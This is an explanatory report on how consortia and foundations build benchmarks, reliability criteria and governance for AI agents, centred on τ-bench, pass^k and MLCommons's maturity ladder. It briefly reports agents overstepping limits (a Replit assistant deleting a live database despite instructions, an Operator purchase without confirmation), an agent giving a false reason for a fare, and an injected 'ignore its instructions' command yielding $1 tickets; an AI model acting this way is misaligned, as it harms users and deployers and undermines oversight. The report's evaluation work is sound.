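# How Industry Groups Set Standards for Evaluating AI Agents

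## What shared tests of AI agents are for and who makes them

An AI agent is an AI system that completes a task by using tools to take a series of actions, such as reading files or issuing refunds. Shared tests of agents are criteria, tasks and scoring rules that several organisations use. They let people who did not build an agent judge whether it is good enough for a job and how it compares with other agents. Companies that build agents write many of these tests, sometimes with university researchers, public bodies or companies that buy agents.

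An online retailer might be deciding whether to let an agent issue refunds without staff approving each one. The retailer would be the deployer, the organisation that puts an agent to work. The firms competing for its business are vendors, a term that covers any company selling models, agents, chips, cloud services or testing tools. They are offering an agentic product, which is an agent packaged and sold for a particular kind of work. Each vendor quotes a success rate, but the rates don't measure the same thing. *Resolution Rate vs. Deflection Rate*, a guide from Fin, which sells a customer-service agent, warns that two vendors can both claim "80% automation" when one has counted conversations that never reached a human and the other has counted problems solved. The first count can include customers who gave up before getting a refund. (In *Resolution Rate*, Fin puts its own agent's average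 at 76%.) Zendesk, a rival, complains that the market has no settled meaning for "resolution". According to Zendesk's *Announcing changes to AI agent reporting*, its reports now separate "contained" resolutions, in which the agent handled the request with no human involvement or follow-up, from "verified" ones, in which further signals confirm the outcome.

MLCommons (2025), an industry consortium, asked its community what evaluations someone would need before launching an agent that can place an order or issue a refund. A consortium is a group of member organisations that jointly write criteria, tests or specifications.

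Even the word "agent" has no agreed meaning. Lassiter and Bent (2026), in *Defining AI Agents*, point out that OpenAI defines an agent by whether it accomplishes tasks independently for a user, while Anthropic defines one by whether a language model directs its own process and choice of tools. Tabassi, Krishnan and colleagues (2026), in *How can we best evaluate agentic AI?*, report on a workshop of more than 40 experts and suggest treating agency as a matter of degree. This is probably the right approach for the retailer, who needs to know which records the system can change and how often it changes them wrongly.

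### What a benchmark gives a buyer

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which people use to compare systems. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) is a benchmark that covers refund work. It has 115 tasks set in a fictional shop with 500 customers, 50 products and 1,000 orders. The agent receives a written store policy and 15 tools, seven of which can change the shop's records. A separate language model plays the customer, following instructions that the agent cannot see.

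In one task, a customer wants to return a water bottle and to exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. If she can do only one, she wants whichever saves her more, and she wants to know both sums. The shop's policy allows only one return or exchange per delivered order. The correct outcome is that the agent records a return of the bottle, refunded to her credit card, and gives her the figures 54.04 and 41.64. When the conversation ends, a program compares the shop's database with the correct final version and searches the agent's messages for the two figures. The agent gets one point if both checks succeed and zero otherwise. It can otherwise word its replies and look up information as it likes. The full record of what the agent did on the task, including model responses and tool calls, is called its trajectory.

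A public score on tasks like these lets a buyer discard weak products early and spend its own testing effort on a few candidates. *Agentic Product Maturity Ladder V0.1* (McGregor, Nathani and colleagues, 2025), which sets out MLCommons's scheme for grading agents in stages, describes this use of benchmarks. It also describes their use by developers' release teams, which need a standard to meet before launch, and by outside auditors, who check what companies say about their products. The paper distinguishes research benchmarks, which serve science or the improvement of models, from product benchmarks, which are meant to show people how reliable an agent is for a particular purpose. McGregor and colleagues consider most current benchmarks, including τ-bench, to be research benchmarks.

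They argue that a research benchmark can only provide evidence that agents are not ready for real use. If no agent can solve τ-bench's airline tasks, then no agent is ready to book flights, but an agent that does solve them may have exploited a quirk of the test. The reasoning is sound but incomplete, because a low score can also mislead. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) discarded 24 of the 50 original airline tasks because an earlier audit had found errors in them, such as wrong answer keys and ambiguous instructions. Accuracy then rose significantly across the models they tested, so faults in the test had caused some of the earlier failures.

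### Why agents are harder to test than answers

To test a chatbot on a factual question, an examiner needs only the question and the right answer. But an agent's later steps depend on its earlier ones, so a small mistake can spoil everything that follows. If a refund takes 20 steps and an agent gets each one right 98% of the time, with no chance to recover from a mistake, it will finish correctly about 67% of the time. Real agents sometimes notice and fix their errors, so this estimate is too low for many tasks. Still, Tabassi and colleagues note that errors can compound over long jobs and that researchers have barely begun to test agents on them.

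An agent's steps can also change things outside the conversation. A wrong answer has no effect until someone acts on it, but an agent that issues a wrong refund has already moved the money. When Rabanser and colleagues examined trajectories from τ-bench's airline tasks, incorrect charges and refunds were the most common violation across all the models. They also cite real-world cases in which an assistant from the coding company Replit deleted a live database despite instructions forbidding it, and OpenAI's Operator agent made a purchase without the user's confirmation. A plain success rate gives a harmless formatting error the same weight as a deleted database.

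Luck also affects test results, since the same agent can succeed at a task on one attempt and fail on the next. Rabanser and colleagues ran every task five times on 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026, turning off the models' usual source of randomness wherever the settings allowed. Results still differed from run to run. Over that period, accuracy rose but reliability improved only a little.

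Yao and colleagues devised a measure for this, pass^k, the share of tasks that an agent completes in all of k separate attempts. If an agent succeeds in c out of n runs of a task, the estimate for that task is the number of ways to choose k runs from the c successes, divided by the number of ways to choose k runs from all n. The benchmark's score is the average over tasks. For example, an agent that completes a task in six runs out of eight has an ordinary success rate of 75%. For k = 4, there are 15 ways to pick four successes and 70 ways to pick any four runs, so pass^4 is about 21%. Programmers often use a more lenient measure, pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts works. On the same task, pass@4 is 100%. pass@k suits someone who can try four pieces of code and keep the one that runs, but not a shop whose agent issues refunds, because the shop can't issue four refunds and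 keep only the best one.

How much inconsistency a buyer can tolerate depends on whether the agent is supervised. Rabanser and colleagues argue that an agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may make a useful assistant, because a person checks its work. They would not accept the same agent running unattended, as the retailer intends.

The last difficulty is the harness, the software around a model that supplies tools, runs the task and records the score. It also controls what information carries over from one step to the next. Many researchers call all or part of it a scaffold. When two models are tested in different harnesses, a difference in their scores may come from the harnesses, so the scores can't be treated as a comparison of the models.

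A dispute over ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games that come without instructions, showed how much the harness can affect a model's score. In July 2026, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* objected to the low official results for the company's GPT-5.6 Sol model. The scores tripled with a harness that let the model keep its earlier reasoning and condense long histories. ARC Prize, which owns the benchmark, now reports results under both conditions. Its *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the later model 62.7% with the standard harness, in which it carries forward only the notes it chooses to write, and 98.6% with OpenAI's preferred features, at the same reasoning effort. Both scores are legitimate. The standard harness compares models under identical, minimal conditions, while the second measures what a model can do with the features its maker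 designed for it.

The same thing happens on practical work. In *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) examined a software repair test on which six leading models, all in one harness, scored within 4.9 percentage points of each other. Moving one model, Claude Opus 4.5, to a different harness raised its score by 9.5 points. The comparison somewhat overstates the harness's relative effect because the six models were already close, and Zhang and colleagues limit their claim to long tasks and closely matched models. Chance also affects scores. In *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026), changing only the harness shifted one model's result by as much as four tasks out of 15, but repeating an identical run of another model shifted its result by two.

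Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, measured the problem across 22 benchmarks. They used a reliability coefficient that runs from 0 to 1 and gives the share of variation in scores that reflects real differences between the things under comparison. For ranking models, it is:

reliability = M / (M + MT/t + MH/h + E/(t × h))

Here M is the variance from lasting differences between models, MT the variance from some models suiting some tasks, MH the variance from some models suiting some harnesses, and E the leftover noise; t and h are the numbers of tasks and harnesses. Adding tasks shrinks MT/t and the noise term but not MH/h. This is why Hardy and colleagues found that, with the few harnesses the leaderboards covered, even infinitely many similar tasks would raise the reliability of model rankings by at most 0.097.

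Their results show that rankings of complete systems, each a fixed pairing of model and harness, are more reliable than rankings of the underlying models. Reliability ranged from 0.935 to 0.994 for complete systems and from 0.148 to 0.841 for models, depending on the benchmark. The retailer is buying a complete system, so it can put some trust in a ranking of such systems, provided that the vendor sells the same combination it tested and that the benchmark's tasks resemble the retailer's own, which the reliability coefficient doesn't measure.

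### Criterion, benchmark, certification, protocol

People who discuss standards for agents often run together four different things.

A criterion is a requirement that an agent must meet. In McGregor and colleagues' scheme, for example, an agent must get the user's explicit consent before it does anything with significant or irreversible consequences.

A benchmark may not measure what a buyer cares about. τ-bench's shop policy requires the customer's confirmation before a return. Yao and colleagues acknowledge that an agent could skip this step and still earn full marks, because the scoring program checks only the final database and the required figures. A retailer worried about consent would need a different test, or someone to read the trajectories.

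In certification, someone vouches for the test result. An outside auditor might sign a statement that a particular version of a refund agent met a stated threshold on a stated date, much as aviation authorities certify aircraft systems before they enter service. Tabassi and colleagues doubt that the evidence for such statements exists yet, because a certificate based on benchmark scores has little support if those scores do not reliably predict how an agent behaves in use. Vendors also update models and harnesses often, and after an update the certificate may describe a product that is no longer sold.

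A protocol specifies how systems connect. The Model Context Protocol, which Anthropic released in 2024, sets out how an agent's software requests a list of tools from an outside system, such as a shop's order database, and then calls them. An agent can follow the protocol and still use those tools wrongly, for example by refunding the wrong customer.

### Who writes the tests

Vendors write some of the best-known tests themselves. Yao and colleagues, for instance, worked at Sierra, which sells customer-service agents. Beyond the vendors, six kinds of body make shared tests or the rules behind them:

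- Consortia such as MLCommons bring vendors, deployers and researchers together to write criteria and benchmarks jointly.
- Coalitions of buyers or of security firms write down what they want from agents, usually for one industry or one type of risk.
- Private evaluators, some of them businesses and some non-profits like ARC Prize, run their own tests and publish the scores.
- Universities build research benchmarks and run public leaderboards; Princeton's, according to *TAU-bench Airline*, withdrew one harness's results in December 2025 because the harness contained examples from the test.
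- Government institutes, among them France's national metrology laboratory and NIST in the United States, contribute measurement expertise and convene the other groups.
- Formal standards bodies such as the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) issue documents through recognised consensus procedures, in which national members comment and vote on drafts.

Only the last of these produces a formal standard. A de facto standard is a test or rule that most of a market uses even though no authority requires it. MLCommons announced in 2025 that its collaborators would develop an "open agent reliability evaluation standard", meaning a document issued by a consortium. It could become a de facto standard if enough vendors and buyers adopt it, and a formal one if a body such as ISO approves it through its own procedure.

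Sierra's *𝜏³-Bench*, which introduces an enlarged version of the company's benchmark, calls the original "the de facto standard" for researchers, model builders and businesses. Sierra is praising its own work, but other groups' use of the benchmark lends the claim some support. McGregor and colleagues took their results for three of four real tasks from τ-bench's public leaderboard, and the Princeton researchers use the benchmark too, so its faults affect work well beyond Sierra's. Sierra has merged corrections from outsiders, including Amazon and Anthropic, into the airline, retail and telecom tasks. In October 2026, *J-tau*, which describes a Japanese counterpart, still reported tasks in the benchmark that no agent could solve or that had no single right answer.

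## Who belongs to these groups and who decides

Sierra runs τ-bench, so it decides which corrections to accept. In a consortium, the members share such decisions, so a buyer who relies on the result needs to know who the members are, what they pay, and which of them can vote.

MLCommons grew out of MLPerf, a set of benchmarks that measure how fast computer systems train and run AI models. It launched in December 2020, according to its *Our Five Key Principles*. In November 2023 it started its AI Risk & Reliability working group, which now handles the work on agents. MLCommons has more than 125 members, including technology companies, academics and researchers, according to its *Our Members*.

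MLCommons's members also fund it. In slides written before its launch, MLCommons explained what each kind of backer would gain. Chip makers would get a bigger market as more companies took up machine learning, while large software companies could "ensure benchmarks match your use case". The first of its five founding principles was to grow machine-learning markets and make the world a better place. MLCommons was open from the start about its members' commercial reasons for joining.

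Competitors who agree on shared rules may violate antitrust law, so MLCommons reports changes in its membership to the US government, which publishes them. For example, two companies and three individuals had joined and three companies had left, according to a notice in the Federal Register (2025).

### What membership costs and who can vote

MLCommons accepts companies, universities, non-profits, government bodies and individuals, but it doesn't give them all the same rights. MLCommons' *Get Involved* sets out these main terms:

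| Member | Yearly fee | Vote |
|---|---|---|
| Company with 500 or more employees | $90,000 | Yes |
| Company with 10 to 499 employees | $18,000 | Yes |
| Non-profit or government body with 500 or more employees | $90,000 | No |
| Non-profit or government body with 10 to 499 employees | $18,000 | No |
| University faculty member | Free | Yes |
| Organisation with fewer than 10 employees | Free | None listed |
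| Individual | Free | None listed |

Paying members also owe a one-time joining fee equal to a year's dues. A retailer with 3,000 employees would pay $180,000 in its first year. These prices may be out of date, since MLCommons announced on the same page that fees would rise from June 2025. An earlier version of the membership page, *Join Our Community*, listed annual dues of $15,000 for small companies.

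A non-profit with 20 employees, such as a consumer charity, would pay as much as a start-up of the same size but have no vote. The same is true of government laboratories, although they have some of the deepest expertise in measurement. University faculty, however, get a vote at no charge after six months as individual members.

Representatives of MLCommons' voting members elect its board of directors and can stand for it themselves. MLCommons also holds elections for the chairs of its working groups. In *Congratulations and Welcome to our new WG Chairs and BoD members* (April 2024), David Kanter, then the executive director, reported that all four directors whose seats were up had won re-election. They came from NVIDIA, Intel, Harvard and Myrtle.ai, a small company that works on efficient hardware and software for AI. The Harvard seat was reserved for an academic and the Myrtle.ai seat for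 a small organisation, so large companies can't win every place on the board.

The chairs' employers give a better idea of who does the work. Of the 19 people elected to chair working groups, 12 worked for companies, including three at Google. Three others came from a university, a cancer hospital and a US national laboratory. The remaining four had no listed employer, so an unaffiliated person can evidently rise quite high in MLCommons. But most people belong through their employers, as Kanter explained in an earlier call for elections, and a company that pays someone to chair a group for two years gets a lot of say over that group's agenda.

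US export policy limits what some MLCommons members may do. Organisations on the restricted lists of the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security may join, but they may not chair a working group, sit on the board or take part in benchmark reviews that are closed to the public.

### How a proposal becomes a release

If the retailer wants MLCommons to test whether agents ever refund the same order twice, it can suggest this without paying anything. According to MLCommons' *AI Risk & Reliability*, the working group welcomes volunteers with no previous experience and meets for half an hour every Monday. The founders had planned to make working groups members-only, according to their slides. Several MLPerf groups still require people to join as members or as affiliates, a separate status that lets them follow the work as "silent participants" but not submit results.

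The working group has four workstreams, on agents, security, multimodal systems (which handle images or sound as well as text) and the scaling and analysis of tests. The retailer's engineer would take the idea to the agentic workstream, which holds its own weekly meetings, and would have to persuade the leads who organise it and the regular attendees.

This kind of persuasion has worked at least once. The workstream's main product so far is the Agentic Product Maturity Ladder, the scheme for grading agents in stages. McGregor and colleagues explain that they made protecting confidential information a separate level from other security properties because organisations in the workstream, which they don't name, thought it important enough.

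For larger decisions, the founding slides recommend "grudging consensus" over votes of 51 to 49.

 

Deciding by consensus protects a minority from being outvoted, but it gives the most influence to people who can attend meetings every week. Vendors are more likely than retailers to pay staff to do so.

In the MLPerf groups, a smaller team called a task force usually builds each new test. In *Congratulations to MLPerf Inference v6.0*, Kanter (2026) names six task force chairs who worked on a set of speed tests whose results came out in April 2026. Three were from NVIDIA and one each from Meta, Dell and Krai. All of these companies except Meta also submitted results in that round, so most of the chairs helped write tests that their own companies would take. A practical reason is that building such a test takes expertise and engineering time, which hardware companies have. Buyers can contribute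 too. Shopify, which provides software for online shops, supplied the data for a test of models that read both images and text, and one of its employees helped lead the work.

When companies disagree about a result, the dispute goes to a review committee. Under MLPerf's rules, the committee can exclude a submission or depart from the rules if two-thirds of the submitters agree, for instance because a submission is deceptive. Two-thirds of the 24 submitters in April 2026 would be 16 votes if each had one. The committee's decisions set no precedent, so anyone who wants a lasting change has to get it written into the rules. The rules also include a warning against arguing over details to disqualify competitors, which is a temptation whenever rivals review each other.

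This procedure wouldn't help the retailer, because it covers results that companies have already submitted. In a dispute over what the ladder should require, there are no submitters to settle it. The workstream would presumably try to reach consensus, under the authority of the working group's chairs.

### Who wrote the maturity ladder

The ladder has 39 authors, and McGregor and colleagues state what each one did. The table below counts each author once, by the first affiliation listed. "Companies" includes vendors, consultancies and start-ups, as well as ARTIFEX Labs, whose legal status the paper doesn't give. "Non-profits" includes the World Economic Forum and Nasscom, an Indian technology industry association.

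| Role | Companies | Universities | Non-profits | MLCommons | Government | Independent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workstream leads | 0 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Writers | 6 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 12 |
| Workstream members | 6 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 15 |
| Commenters | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 7 |
| Working group chair | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Total | 16 | 9 | 5 | 3 | 2 | 4 | 39 |

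Companies employ 16 of the authors (41%), more than any other group. Half of those 16 work for the large technology vendors Google, Intel, Meta, Microsoft, Qualcomm and ServiceNow.

None of the four workstream leads lists a company as their first affiliation. Sean McGregor is at AVERI, a non-profit that works on AI auditing, Deepak Nathani is at the University of California, Santa Barbara, and Lama Saouma and Fazl Barez are at Oxford. Barez also lists the company Martian, so counting every author with any company affiliation would raise the companies' total to 17.

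The chair, Peter Mattson, is a senior engineer at Google. He is also president of MLCommons, which he co-founded, and previously chaired the MLPerf consortium. MLCommons lists a second chair for the working group, Joaquin Vanschoren of Eindhoven University of Technology, who is not among the ladder's authors. An employee of a company that sells agents therefore holds senior positions above the people writing the criteria, both in the working group and in MLCommons. This doesn't show that Google shaped the ladder, and the paper credits Mattson only as chair.

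A count like this shows who took part but not how much influence each person had. One determined writer can affect a document more than ten commenters, and a Google engineer is counted the same as the founder of a tiny start-up.

The paper reports real results for four tasks, including booking flights, managing retail orders and giving technical support for mobile phones, but no author lists an airline, a retailer or a phone company as an employer. Some of the vendors surely use agents themselves, and two authors are consultants at McKinsey, which advises companies that buy agents. Still, the paper's stated purpose is to inform decisions about adopting agents, and the people who make those decisions in the industries it covers had little direct part in writing it. OpenAI and Anthropic, whose models power many agents, are also missing from the author list.

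### The Agentic AI Foundation

OpenAI and Anthropic back a different body, the Agentic AI Foundation. The Linux Foundation, a non-profit that hosts shared software projects such as the Linux operating system, launched it in December 2025. According to The Sociable's *With 190 organizations now in the Agentic AI Foundation, Solvd joins*, the new foundation began with three projects. Anthropic contributed the Model Context Protocol, OpenAI contributed AGENTS.md, a convention for giving instructions to coding agents, and the payments company Block contributed goose, a software framework for building agents.

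The foundation governs protocols and software but does not set criteria for how well an agent must do a job. The Linux Foundation's *Agentic AI Foundation Adds 43 New Members* (2026) describes the foundation's work as open standards for protocols, tooling and frameworks, and none of its three founding projects is a benchmark. The foundation offers some members early access to "conformance programs", according to an April 2026 version of the Agentic AI Foundation's *Members*, though conformance normally means only that software follows a specification.

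The Agentic AI Foundation's membership grew from 146 organisations in February 2026 to 305 in October (Agentic AI Foundation, 2026). Recent arrivals include Royal Bank of Canada and the Gates Foundation, which are more likely to use agents than to sell them.

Power within the foundation depends much more openly on money than it does at MLCommons. The Agentic AI Foundation has four tiers:

- Platinum members pay $350,000 and get a guaranteed seat on the governing board. They vote on governance and policy, and have a say in strategy, the budget and the approval of new projects. There are only eight places, and all are taken.
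- Gold members pay $200,000. They can nominate candidates for a shared seat on the board, which they fill by election.
- Silver members pay between $5,000 and $75,000, depending on their number of employees. They can join working groups, propose new ones and chair them, but the tier comes with no seat on the board.
- Associate members pay nothing. This tier is open only to approved non-profits, universities and government bodies, and it carries no vote and no place on the board.

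These prices are for organisations that already belong to the Linux Foundation, and others pay up to $20,000 more. If the retailer with 3,000 employees did not already belong, it would pay $55,000 to join at the Silver level. That is less than a third of its first-year cost at MLCommons, but at MLCommons it would get a vote for the board.

NinjaTech AI, a member company, lists the eight Platinum members as Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Block, Bloomberg, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. Most of them sell models, agents or cloud services. The board's chair, David Nalley, works for Amazon Web Services. NIST, the US government's measurement institute, joined in 2026 as an Associate, so it has no vote.

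The two organisations therefore have a similar weakness, because both admit public bodies and charities but don't let them vote, at least on the standard terms. MLCommons does more to offset this by giving academics a vote free of charge and electing its directors, whereas the Agentic AI Foundation reserves no board seat for academics or small companies. Such gaps in representation matter less for a protocol than they would for a benchmark, because developers will notice if a protocol they use works badly, while a buyer may never find out that a benchmark was too easy.

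### A consortium announced by a vendor

Trust3 AI, a company that sells software for monitoring and securing AI agents, announced the AI Trust and Security Consortium on August 11, 2026. Its press release, *AI Trust and Security Consortium (AITSC) Launches to Set Peer-Defined Standards* (2026), describes the consortium as an independent, peer-governed initiative to set standards for AI in large companies. Applicants fill in a form on Trust3 AI's account, and the company's chief executive, Balaji Ganesan, speaks for the project in the release.

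The plan is for up to 50 senior security and technology executives to write control frameworks, reference designs for secure systems and guidance for company boards. Trust3 AI named three founding members: Ulf Mattsson, who founded the data-security company Protegrity; Lori Higham, president of Secure Cloud Provider; and Maggie Amato, a security executive formerly at Salesforce and Dell. Trust3 AI presented no finished standard at the launch. It also did not state a membership fee or say who would pay for the work.

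The case for such a group is reasonable because few companies will publicly discuss what Amato says she wants to know: what broke at a company the size of hers, what caught the problem and what it cost. Members are to share incidents and their experience of vendors' products under a confidentiality agreement. Independence matters most in these discussions, because if Trust3 AI's staff can see them, the company will learn where its competitors' products fail and which large companies need help. The release contains nothing about whether the staff will have access.

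A vendor's role in founding a group doesn't settle whether the group is independent, since vendors also supplied the Agentic AI Foundation's first projects. But that foundation publishes its membership prices and the rights that come with them, so an outsider can work out who controls it. The AI Trust and Security Consortium left its charter for the founding members to help write, so when Trust3 AI claimed the consortium was independent, no published rules supported the claim. A buyer given one of the consortium's frameworks should ask for the charter and a list of funders, and without them should treat the framework as a vendor's document.

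## How MLCommons writes reliability criteria for agents

Unlike the AI Trust and Security Consortium, MLCommons has published draft criteria. Its Agentic Product Maturity Ladder, dated December 2025, contains 15 principles arranged in levels. MLCommons would grade an agent separately for each task, so the same product could reach a high level for issuing refunds and a low one for booking flights.

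### From four categories to eight levels

In May 2025, MLCommons (2025) hoped to announce a proof-of-concept benchmark for agents by the end of the year. A month later, after a summit on the subject, it set out a plan with four categories of evaluation: correctness, safety, security and control. The ladder, published that December, has eight levels instead. McGregor and colleagues don't explain the change, but the wording of the principles shows roughly where each category fits in the ladder.

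Correctness became the "capable" level, which covers ordinary circumstances, and part of the "robust" level, which covers unusual ones. Control and security each became a level, though the workstream moved confidentiality out of security and into an earlier level. Safety has no level of its own, but parts of it appear under "bounded", which keeps an agent from acting outside the work it was tested on, and under "robust", which includes preventing or limiting harm. The last level, "reliable", contains several principles that don't fit neatly into any of the four categories, such as giving truthful explanations.

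Four parallel categories would have told MLCommons what to test but not what to test first. The ladder adds an order.

### What each level requires

McGregor and colleagues attach a question to each level and illustrate most of the principles with an airline's booking agent:

| Level | Question | An example of failure |
|---|---|---|
| R0 Research grade | Is there enough research evidence that the agent may be able to do the task? | Agents score poorly on research benchmarks for booking flights |
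| R1 Capable | Can the agent do the task? | It books Paris for a customer who asked for London |
| R2 Bounded | Will it stay within its supported tasks? | It tries to buy concert tickets through the airline's booking system |
| R3a Confidential | Will it protect confidential information? | It books a customer onto an ex-girlfriend's flight, revealing her plans |
| R3b Controlled | Does it act at the user's direction? | It charges a stored credit card without asking |
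| R3c Robust | Does it handle unusual circumstances properly? | It retries a failed payment so often that the airline loses its card processing |
| R4 Secure | Does it resist attack? | It sells first-class tickets for $1 because a customer told it to ignore its instructions |
| R5 Reliable | Is its behaviour consistent and helpful? | It gives a false reason for a high fare |

R0 comes first because it takes MLCommons very little work. Other people have already built the research benchmarks and published the scores. R1 checks the same ability with a test designed for buyers. McGregor and colleagues put R1 ahead of the remaining levels because few people will care whether an agent keeps secrets if it can't do the job.

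R2 comes next because the later claims depend on a defined scope. If tests show that a refund agent protects customers' data while it handles refunds, the shop still doesn't know what happens if the agent also agrees to negotiate prices. A firm boundary also reduces testing, since nobody has to test the agent on tasks it refuses.

MLCommons could test the three R3 levels in parallel. An agent that sometimes leaks information may still be useful to a deployer who limits what data it can reach and who can talk to it. A controlled agent suits work with more serious consequences, and a robust one suits less orderly conditions.

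Security comes late in the order for two reasons. Agents that are not bounded, confidential or robust can seldom resist an attacker, so a security test would mostly confirm weaknesses that earlier tests had already found. Attackers also tend to make an agent break one of the earlier requirements, for example by revealing data, so security tests can reuse much of the earlier material. R5 comes last because it covers any properties that the other levels miss.

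To test a principle, MLCommons would look for hazards (bad things that might happen) and failure modes (the ways they might come about). For a refund agent, one hazard is paying a customer twice. One possible failure mode is that the payment system responds slowly, so the agent treats the first attempt as failed and tries again.

Each principle must also meet four conditions. It must leave vendors free to decide how to build the agent, address a risk of harm, describe something people would want more of, and be possible to confirm. McGregor and colleagues accept either direct evidence or an unambiguous declaration by the deployer as confirmation. Accepting declarations is a weakness, because a shop's statement that its agent always asks for consent is much weaker evidence than a test in which the agent does so.

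McGregor and colleagues found no existing benchmark for ten of the 15 principles, including asking the user's consent, handling ambiguous requests and recovering from system failures. Most of what the ladder requires above R2 therefore depends on tests that do not exist yet.

### Why the expensive tests wait

Agents could do thousands of different tasks, and building a trustworthy benchmark for each would take immense work. McGregor and colleagues call this the scale problem. They propose building a product benchmark only after research benchmarks suggest that at least one product is nearly ready for the task. MLCommons would build the tests for each later level only after some agent had passed the level before it.

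Product benchmarks are expensive because it takes many tests to support a claim of high reliability. In the paper's example, MLCommons tells an airline that customers successfully make bookings 99.9% of the time. To support that figure with 95% confidence, testers would need about 3,000 independent bookings without a failure, because an agent with a true success rate of 99.9% has a 5% chance of completing that many in a row. By comparison, τ-bench's retail test has 115 tasks.

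A product benchmark also has to stay secret and up to date, or vendors will train their agents on it. MLCommons plans to publish the kinds of task it tests, such as initiating a return, but to withhold the test cases from developers except for limited purposes such as debugging. For agents marketed as general-purpose, it may keep whole areas of work secret. If a vendor knows only that the test will cover customer service, and its agent does well on both airline and retail work, that is some evidence that the agent could also handle cinema tickets or plumbers' appointments.

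McGregor and colleagues treat poor performance on the relevant research benchmark as strong evidence that a task isn't ready for a product benchmark, which is reasonable as long as the research benchmark is sound. They also count the absence of any research benchmark as strong evidence, but this is much weaker, because researchers may not have written one yet. A company could be selling a good agent for processing warranty claims, and under this rule the agent couldn't be placed on the ladder until somebody published a research benchmark for that task.

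### The bodega example

No real agent had gone beyond R0 when the ladder came out, so McGregor and colleagues demonstrate it with four imaginary agents and the task of ordering stock for a bodega, a small convenience store in a city. Clive-3.7 is a general-purpose agent whose developer trained it partly on BodegaBench, an imaginary research benchmark for the task. The other three agents are adaptations of Clive. BodegaBot's developers retrained it on extensive data from real bodegas and added safeguards, InventoryAI's developers trained it further on BodegaBench, and CarLogic's developers built it to sell cars.

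MLCommons gives illustrative scores for the four agents on the ladder's web page, and they match the bodega example:

| Agent | R0 | R1 | R2 | R3a | R3b | R3c | R4 and R5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BodegaBot | 98% | 90% | 95% | Pending | 84% | 23% | Not eligible |
| InventoryAI | 95% | 54% | Not eligible | Not eligible | Not eligible | Not eligible | Not eligible |
| Clive-3.7 | 83% | 51% | Not eligible | Not eligible | Not eligible | Not eligible | Not eligible |
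| CarLogic | 81% | 51% | Not eligible | Not eligible | Not eligible | Not eligible | Not eligible |

BodegaBot and InventoryAI are 36 points apart at R1, but a shopkeeper who saw only their R0 scores would think they were almost equally good. Extra training put InventoryAI 12 points ahead of Clive on the research benchmark but only three points ahead on the product benchmark, so InventoryAI had mostly learned to do well on the research benchmark itself.

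Because of this risk, McGregor and colleagues trust a research benchmark's result when an agent fails, but not when it succeeds. An agent that does badly even on a public test its developers could practise on is unlikely to cope with a real shop, unless the test is faulty.

The ladder also reduces testing. In this example, testing all four agents at all seven levels above R0 would take 28 sets of tests, but MLCommons would need only eight: R1 for every agent, then R2 and the three parts of R3 for BodegaBot. It wouldn't have to build the R4 and R5 benchmarks for this task yet, because no product is eligible for them.

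The shopkeeper learns that only BodegaBot is worth trying, and that it performs badly when anything unusual happens. She would still have to test it in her own shop.

In its example, the paper describes CarLogic as the only adaptation of Clive that fails to do reasonably well on research benchmarks. Yet CarLogic scores just two points below Clive at R0, and MLCommons still tests it at R1. The paper gives no pass mark that would explain why CarLogic's score falls short or why testing continues.

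### Four runs in a row

McGregor and colleagues report three of their four real results as pass^4, the measure of consistency that Yao and colleagues devised. Yao and colleagues estimate it as the proportion of all possible groups of four runs in which every run succeeded. For the agent with six successes in eight runs, that gives 21%. Raising the observed success rate to the power of four is simpler and gives 32%, but this method overestimates pass^4 on average, a bias that Yao and colleagues' estimator avoids. The bias arises because a lucky set of runs raises the result by more than an equally unlucky set lowers it.

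An ordinary success rate doesn't determine pass^4, because it also matters how the failures are spread across tasks. The following three agents all succeed on 90% of their attempts:

- The first succeeds 90% of the time on every task. Its pass^4 is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or 66%.
- The second always succeeds on half of the tasks and succeeds 80% of the time on the other half. Its pass^4 is the average of 100% and 41%, or 70%.
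- The third always succeeds on nine tasks out of ten and never on the tenth. Its pass^4 is 90%.

A shop would probably find the last agent easiest to manage because it could learn which refunds that agent gets wrong and send those to staff, whereas the first agent might get any refund wrong.

Real agents seem to succeed consistently on some tasks, intermittently on others, and almost never on the rest. Help Net Security's *macOS is becoming a proving ground for AI agents* (2026) reports results from MacAgentBench, a set of 676 tasks on Apple computers. The best combination of model and harness solved 85.2% of tasks at least once in four tries but only 58.6% all four times. An agent with the same chance of success on every task would need to succeed about 87% of the time to reach 58.6%, and it would almost never fail the same task four times, whereas this one failed 14.8% of tasks all four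 times.

pass^4 has limits as a guide for buyers. The choice of four runs is a convention, and with eight runs the first agent in the list would fall to 43%. Nor does the measure give the number of mistakes to expect. If a shop issues 10,000 refunds a month and they resemble the test tasks, any of the three agents would get about 1,000 of them wrong.

### The first real results

McGregor and colleagues drew on three research benchmarks that simulate four jobs. Three of the jobs come from τ-bench and its successor τ²-bench.

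In the airline booking task, the agent books, changes and cancels flights, processes refunds and answers questions for simulated customers. It works with a database of 500 customers, 300 flights between 20 US cities and 2,000 reservations, and it must follow the airline's policies. McGregor and colleagues judged that the leading agents' four-run scores were too low to justify an R1 benchmark.

**Retail orders.** This is the fictional shop with the water bottle and the pet bed. They reached the same conclusion.

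**Telephone support.** The agent helps a customer whose mobile phone has lost service or can't send picture messages. It can look up the customer's plan and turn on roaming, but only the simulated customer can operate the phone, for example by switching off airplane mode. The agent therefore has to find the fault and talk the customer through part of the repair. The risk of failure over four interactions was, in the paper's words, "still too high".

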